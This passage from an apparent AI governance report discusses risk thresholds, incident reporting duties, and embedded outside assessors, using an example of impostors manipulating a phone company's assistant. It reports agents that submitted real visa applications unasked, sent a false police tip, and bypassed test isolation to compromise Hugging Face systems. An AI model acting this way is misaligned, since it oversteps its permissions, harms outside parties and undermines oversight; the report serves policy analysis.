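Every figure in this table has a unit, which answers the objection about ranks. The table also separates frequent small losses from rare large ones, although the company should add the worst loss it considers plausible, because the usual loss doesn't show that either. The last row may be the most useful, because a composite score would have to omit the third scenario, which amounts to counting it as zero, or include an invented figure that nobody could later distinguish from a measured one.

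The profile only partly solves the problem of guessed probabilities looking precise. A range of 0.1 to 2 at least makes the uncertainty visible, but "2 to 10 per cent" is still a guess. The company could improve that estimate by following up fraudulent transfers to see how many ended in theft.

The profile protects least against gaming. Suppose expected thefts are 0.12 a month, just above the limit, and a manager lowers the guessed chance of theft from 5 to 4 per cent. Expected thefts fall to 0.096 and the transfer tool stays on. With a single score, nobody outside the team would notice. A profile with dated entries makes gaming easier to catch, but only if somebody checks them. An auditor who did could see that the guess changed in the week the limit was crossed and ask what evidence had come in.

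There is still a reasonable case for a single level. A director who must decide by Friday whether to leave the transfer tool on needs a yes or a no, which forty rows of ranges do not provide. A regulator with ten inspectors and a thousand companies has to rank the companies. If the scheme does not provide a summary, people will make their own, probably by looking at whichever row is red.

A decision rule can provide the summary without averaging. The phone company could require staff approval for transfers once any scenario passes its limit, and add up only losses in the same unit. It would still have to choose whether to compare the middle or the top of the estimated range with the limit. Before the rise, the impostor scenario had a middle estimate of 0.1 and a top of about 0.7, so a rule based on the top would have restricted a tool that was probably within its limit. Using the top makes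 sense when a mistake would be disastrous, and the middle when staff can easily correct it. Tiers are good enough for roughly ranking many systems, provided nobody takes an unchanged tier to mean unchanged risk.

### What outside groups asked NIST for

Several of these ideas reached NIST years ago in comments on its drafts. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, sent NIST several responses in 2024. In *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments under the Executive Order*, sent in February, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) recommended combining fixed rules with estimates of risk. A developer might release a model only if the model met the capability rules and, in their example, raised the chance of a biological attack in the United States by no more than 0.1 per cent. They took the combination from industries such as nuclear power,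 where operators must follow detailed regulations and keep the estimated risk of a radiation leak below 1 in 100,000 a year.

Later that year, in comments on the first draft of AI 800-1, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) warned against deciding whether to release a model solely by comparing its estimated risk with a risk threshold. They wanted NIST to write about thresholds more broadly, including thresholds for capability. These two responses are compatible if risk estimates inform the decision without determining it, which seems right while the estimates are so poor. Schuett, Williams and colleagues also asked for safety cases from developers of the most capable models and for advice on monitoring agents after release.

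The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US non-profit, sent NIST seven recommendations in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024). In one, IAPS asked NIST to recommend response plans for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons or acting without human control. Each plan would specify the thresholds that trigger it. Developers would be able to restrict or withdraw a released model, and would share their plans with government agencies. IAPS wanted developers to agree on common practices because each company's framework used its own definitions.

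Quintin McGrath, a doctoral researcher, commented earlier, while NIST was still drafting the AI RMF. The draft already called for ongoing monitoring and periodic review, but McGrath thought this was too slow because systems, users' expectations and standards can all change at once. McGrath also thought an incident at one organisation should prompt a review at others with similar systems. McGrath asked for continuous sensing of such changes, which would trigger a new risk assessment and sometimes an automatic response.

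NIST's later documents include some of what these groups wanted, but so many people commented that the overlap does not show whose comments influenced NIST.

- **Thresholds and estimates.** The second draft of AI 800-1 has a margin of safety and suggests comparing past risk assessments with what happened. It sets no threshold values.
- **Safety cases.** NIST does not appear to have made these a general request.
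- **Agents.** The October 2026 incident practices cover the monitoring of agents, but mainly during training and testing, whereas GovAI's researchers had asked about agents after release.
- **Incident response.** The Generative AI Profile suggests criteria for switching a system off. The October practices add indicators, drills and notice to government, which is close to the IAPS proposal. But they leave out actions that an attacker directs, and so much of the misuse that IAPS had in mind.
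- **Active reviews.** The final AI RMF asks for monitoring in production and for a stated frequency of review. None of its twelve monitoring outcomes names an event that should set off a new assessment.

### One scheme or one for each sector?

Banking shows why a sector might want its own scheme. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because it adds to risks that banks already manage, such as bad loans and breaches of the law. It also doesn't require banks to add up their AI risk. A bank that had to keep a second, general AI record would do some of the same work twice. Organizations in a sector also know its particular harms and can pool their evidence. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes Assess-AI, a radiology scheme that monitors imaging systems across many hospitals and clinics. People running a general scheme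 would have little idea which measurements to collect from those systems.

Sector schemes are also uneven. The model guidance that the OCC (2026) and other bank regulators issued in April does not apply to generative AI or agents. The November framework covers both, but Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves. Other sectors may have nothing comparable.

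A more basic problem is that a single harm can span more than one sector. For example, an impostor might persuade a phone company's assistant to transfer a customer's phone number, then use that number to empty the customer's bank account. The phone company may record a disputed transfer and the bank a stolen password, with nothing to connect the two records.

The same model may also serve companies in many sectors. Suppose 500 of them use it in assistants like the phone company's, and each has a theft about once every ten months on average. Together they would have about 50 a month. If an update tripled the share of impostors who got through, the total would rise to about 150 a month, but most of the companies would still see no theft in a given month. Only someone who could combine the companies' records by model version would be likely to find the cause quickly.

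It would be sensible for sectors to share a record format but set their own values. The format would be short, covering scenario names, the model version, definitions of an attempt and a success, the events that trigger a review, and a place to record uncertainty. A hospital and a phone company would still choose different indicators and tolerate different error rates. A shared format would cost more than separate ones, and some definitions would fit badly at first. Without shared definitions, though, 500 companies could each document the same fault well and never discover that the others had it too.

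## Who must watch, report and act?

No general federal law in the United States requires an ordinary company to monitor an AI system it uses or to report harm the system causes. Federal agencies and the developers of the most powerful models have some binding duties. Everyone else relies mainly on contracts and goodwill, which is a problem because no organisation holds all the evidence. The developer knows how the model behaved in tests and the deployer knows how customers use it, but the person harmed may never have dealt with either firm.

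### One stolen number, from the customer to the developer

Suppose an update from the developer makes the phone company's assistant easier to persuade. An impostor takes over a customer's number and steals $20,000 from her. The developer's engineers will learn of this only if the news gets through five handovers:

1. **From the customer to the call centre.** Her phone stops working and her money disappears. She may complain only to her bank, because she has no way of knowing that an AI assistant moved her number.
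2. **From the call centre to the fraud team.** An employee restores the number and may close the case as a faulty SIM card.
3. **From the fraud team to the team that runs the assistant.** The fraud team needs the conversation and the tool log to see that the assistant made the transfer. If the bank takes 45 days to investigate and the phone company deletes its logs after 30, the trail ends here.
4. **From the phone company to the developer's support desk.** The phone company can stop the thefts by having staff approve every transfer. After that it has little reason to write to its supplier, and it may not want to send a customer's conversation to another firm.
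5. **From the support desk to the engineers.** Without the model version and the exact messages, nobody can reproduce the fault, and the desk may blame the phone company's settings.

Losses at each handover multiply. In the earlier example of 500 companies using the same model, an update raised thefts from 50 to 150 a month. If half the cases get through each handover, the engineers hear of about 5 a month, compared with 1 or 2 before the update. They could easily overlook that difference among the other complaints they receive. If four in five get through each handover, they hear of about 49, compared with 16 before the update.

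Contracts can require some of these reports. In *Thought for the week*, a lawyer's advice on preparing for AI incidents, Hengesbaugh (2026) recommends writing incident response into supplier agreements. He also advises companies to plan how to save prompts, outputs, and the agent's memory and history of tool use before these disappear. The phone company could ask its developer to announce changes, keep the previous version available for 90 days, and warn it about faults that other customers report. Without that last promise, the developer could fix a fault for one customer without telling the other 499.

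Better records help, but they don't settle who is responsible. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes records of agents' activity that nobody can alter unnoticed, but acknowledges that such a record cannot determine whether an incident is reportable or which operator has to report it.

### When nobody can recall the model

With an open-weight model, the last two handovers may not happen. The phone company may have downloaded the model without a contract, and the developer may not know the company is using it. If the developer learns of a fault, it can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install the correction.

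OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, the services that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. If a version of an open-weight model were faulty, a hosting service could stop offering it to all its customers at once, and the phone company could replace the copy on its own servers. This would work for organisations that want to be safe, but it would do little about a fraudster with a copy at home, who controls that copy and wants it to do harm.

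The developer's last chance to limit that kind of misuse is before it publishes the weights, so there is a good case for a larger margin of safety than for a model it can still change or withdraw. For accidental faults, the developer could keep a voluntary mailing list of deployers, which would be cheap and at least reach those who signed up.

### How prepared organisations are

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. It published the findings on 2 November as IR 8621, *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*. NIST says the report covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It also discusses gaps in preparedness and response, and the roles of the organisations involved.

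The future work NIST lists closely matches the handovers above. It includes monitoring, evidence, the division of responsibilities and sharing information about incidents. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, and to explore new resources for developers. At the workshop, Nelson (2026) explained in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that the current guide, revised in 2025, covers only cybersecurity incidents.

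At the workshop, NIST proposed one line of work to update the cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and another to cover misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. The stolen phone number does not clearly belong to either. The impostor manipulated an AI system, which sounds like an attack, but the result was ordinary fraud. A misstated bill is a malfunction, though it hardly threatens public safety. NIST could reasonably start with the most serious harms, but most deployers will deal with less serious ones far more often.

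The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another presentation from the workshop, separates three activities that people often confuse: information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments, while incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a qualifying event. The Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report can substitute for the ability to respond. Even if the phone company notified a regulator about the thefts within an hour, they could continue until someone switched off the transfer tool.

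Many organisations have not practised doing that. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,800 security professionals worldwide by ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals. Of those surveyed, 64 per cent reported no AI incident exercises and 8 per cent reported regular ones. Forty-eight per cent either said their organisation had no plan for AI incidents or did not know whether it had one.

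*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) gives a higher figure, 71 per cent without an exercise, for organisations in general, but Hinton's breakdown shows that it comes from the 494 European respondents. Both figures are percentages of respondents, several of whom could work for the same employer. Security staff may also be unaware of exercises that another department runs.

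In a separate poll of more than 3,400 professionals, ISACA (2026) found that 56 per cent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system. That may be the more worrying result, since a threshold is of little use if nobody knows how to take the action it requires. The phone company could find out in an afternoon by running a drill in which it pretends that thefts have passed their limit and times how long staff take to switch off the transfer tool and save the logs.

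### People who never chose to use the system

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October include coordinating with affected parties, but they are written for organisations that train or test agents. A person outside those organisations usually has no logs, no contract and no way to tell that an AI system was involved.

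Recent cases support the criticism. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

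OpenAI's tests harmed an outside company more directly. During internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had not instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

The Philadelphia case also exposes a weakness in reporting deadlines, which usually run from when the developer discovers an incident rather than when it happens. Anthropic took roughly two months to discover the false tip and perhaps two weeks to report it, so a 15-day deadline would have made little or no difference to the police. To shorten the delay before discovery, a rule would also have to cover monitoring, for instance by requiring developers to check within a few days which outside websites their agents had contacted.

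Developers have reason to be cautious about what they write down. Hoefer points out that a candid report may establish what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which could help someone suing the company. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests protecting companies from liability, or giving them credit with regulators, when they disclose near misses. That seems reasonable when nobody was hurt, but it would be harder to justify for actual harm, because the people harmed could lose their best evidence in exchange for lessons that mostly benefit others.

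### What counts as an incident

Public databases collect reports from outside the companies. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that two of the best known, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), are voluntary and use different definitions and reporting mechanisms. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harm and near harm, while AIAAIC, as its name indicates, also includes controversies.

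Official definitions of an incident also differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that harm must have occurred under most policy definitions, including those of the EU AI Act and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD classes events that could plausibly lead to harm separately, as hazards. The table applies four definitions to three events, and some of the answers are debatable.

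| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database | October practices (control incident) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor persuades the assistant to move a number, and steals $20,000 | Yes | Yes | No, because an attacker directed the assistant | No |
| The customer cancels the transfer in time | No, but it is a hazard | Yes, as near harm | No | No |
| An agent files real visa applications without instructions | Probably not | Arguably, as near harm | Yes | Probably not |

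None of the three events counts under all four definitions, so adding up totals from different sources would be meaningless. Even a single database gives a poor estimate of how often something happens. Databases that rely on news coverage will contain the strange visa applications but not the phone company's 400 misstated bills a month. Databases are more useful as lists of things that can go wrong, which a company can compare with its own list of harms.

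Who may report matters as much as the definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that take reports from companies, users, victims and other people who know of an incident. The woman with the stolen number could report the incident even if the phone company did not. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes that governments support independent databases so that companies' reports can be checked against other evidence. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, written for the AI Incident Database, McGregor (2026) advises governments to start with security incidents and companies to start by coordinating their legal and engineering work.

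Developers also exchange information privately. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, describes a voluntary agreement under which firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found the details of how the firms use the agreement unclear. Deployers such as the phone company would not automatically learn anything from it.

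### What is binding in December 2026

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges a country's incident reporting by five features: an official channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses, arrangements for sharing information, and published records of incidents that officials have handled. The United States has some of these, but not in a single system. California, for example, legally requires certain developers to report incidents, while the federal practices that cover near misses are voluntary.

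| Instrument | Status | Who watches | What they report, and to whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Binding on federal agencies | The agency using the AI | Uses of AI and waivers, to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Inventory once a year; no general incident deadline |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, with the main duties postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | The provider, with help from deployers | Serious incidents, mostly to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive cases |
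| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Law; signing the code of practice is voluntary | The developer | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| California's SB 53 | State law | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
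| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Federal officials are still designing a process for incidents | The White House task force wants disclosure "immediately" |
| Bills before Congress | Not law | Developers and a new federal regulator | Depends on the bill | Depends on the bill |

**Federal agencies.** M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025, comes closest to a binding federal version of NIST's advice. It covers *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them afterwards and stop using any that do not meet the minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver, so each agency largely checks itself. The memorandum does not bind private businesses such as the phone company, though an agency may put similar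 terms in a contract with its supplier.

**High-risk systems in the EU.** Under the AI Act, the *provider*, usually the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market, must monitor it after sale. A deployer that finds a serious incident must tell the provider. This would make the fourth handover in the phone company's case a legal duty if the company's assistant were high-risk, but an assistant that answers questions about bills would probably not count. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) adds that some providers will report directly to the AI Office instead of to member states, with the same deadlines. The study, which leaves out the United States and China, found only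 three provisions that state both a reporting period and a penalty for failing to report, and two of those come from the EU.

**General-purpose models in the EU.** Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice (2025) sets deadlines for developers that sign it. The first report is due within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers then send updates and a final report. The first report can be short, which partly meets the Frontier Model Forum's objection to deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis.

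California's SB 53 applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines by the computing power used in training. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists some of the events they must report. Two are reportable only if they cause death or bodily injury: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control of a model. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. This is the main way an event that has harmed nobody becomes reportable. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, although few would be able to recognise this kind of deception.

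**The White House.** President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place a month before they have standards to audit against. Hoefer reports that the president's task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process for disclosing incidents, which it said developers must do immediately. No statute backs that requirement, though companies that want government contracts may well comply.

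**Congress.** *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The original version included expectations about reporting serious incidents, according to RadarFirst, a software vendor. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It therefore comes closest to answering Parnes's criticism, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

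No measure now in force clearly requires the phone company to report the stolen number as an AI incident, or the developer to warn its other customers. Telecommunications and banking rules may require reports about the fraud, but they need not mention the model. The easiest improvement might be to have the forms that companies already use for fraud ask whether an AI system was involved and which version.

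### Outsiders with a desk at the developer

Some developers now let outsiders monitor their work from inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of the evaluator METR employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

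OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An assessor with this kind of access could see things that no published test score would reveal, such as which safeguards are off during testing, whether staff investigate near misses, and whether a threshold moved just as a model approached it. An assessor might have asked why nobody had noticed the false police tip for two months. But an agreed scope may limit the assessor to subjects the developer has thought to include.

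Some secrecy is justified. A report that explained how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer had fixed them, and internal documents may contain trade secrets or private data. But redaction can also hide embarrassing findings, and readers cannot tell why a passage was removed. Assessors could publish the number of redactions and a general reason for each, and give the full text to a government body. A fixed limit on how long publication can be delayed would also help, since a warning about a model may be useless once the model has been replaced.

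Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their access but not their authority. Bank examiners work for supervisors such as the OCC, which can demand documents and impose penalties, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them.

This creates a risk of *capture*, in which a watchdog comes to serve the interests of the firm it watches. An assessor that depends on a developer's permission may soften its criticism to keep its access, and its staff may hope for jobs at the company. METR works with both developers, so it can compare their practices and would not lose all its work if one of them ended the arrangement. But if the same few organisations assess every developer, they may all miss the same problems. Letting a regulator choose the assessors, paying them from a common fund and rotating them every few years would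 reduce the risk of capture, though new assessors need months to learn how a developer works.

The leading developers can easily afford to host a few outsiders. Small deployers could not, but few of them would need to. For the phone company, an annual audit of its logs, thresholds and complaints would probably be enough, with an extra check after a serious incident.

Even so, embedded assessment is better than relying only on what developers choose to publish. It covers the developer's side of the problem, including unreleased models that no customer can see. But embedded assessors would learn about stolen phone numbers only if the reports had passed through the five handovers, so somebody also has to check whether deployers' complaints reach the engineers. METR's staff could do part of this by sampling complaints from the support desk and tracing each one to see where it stopped.
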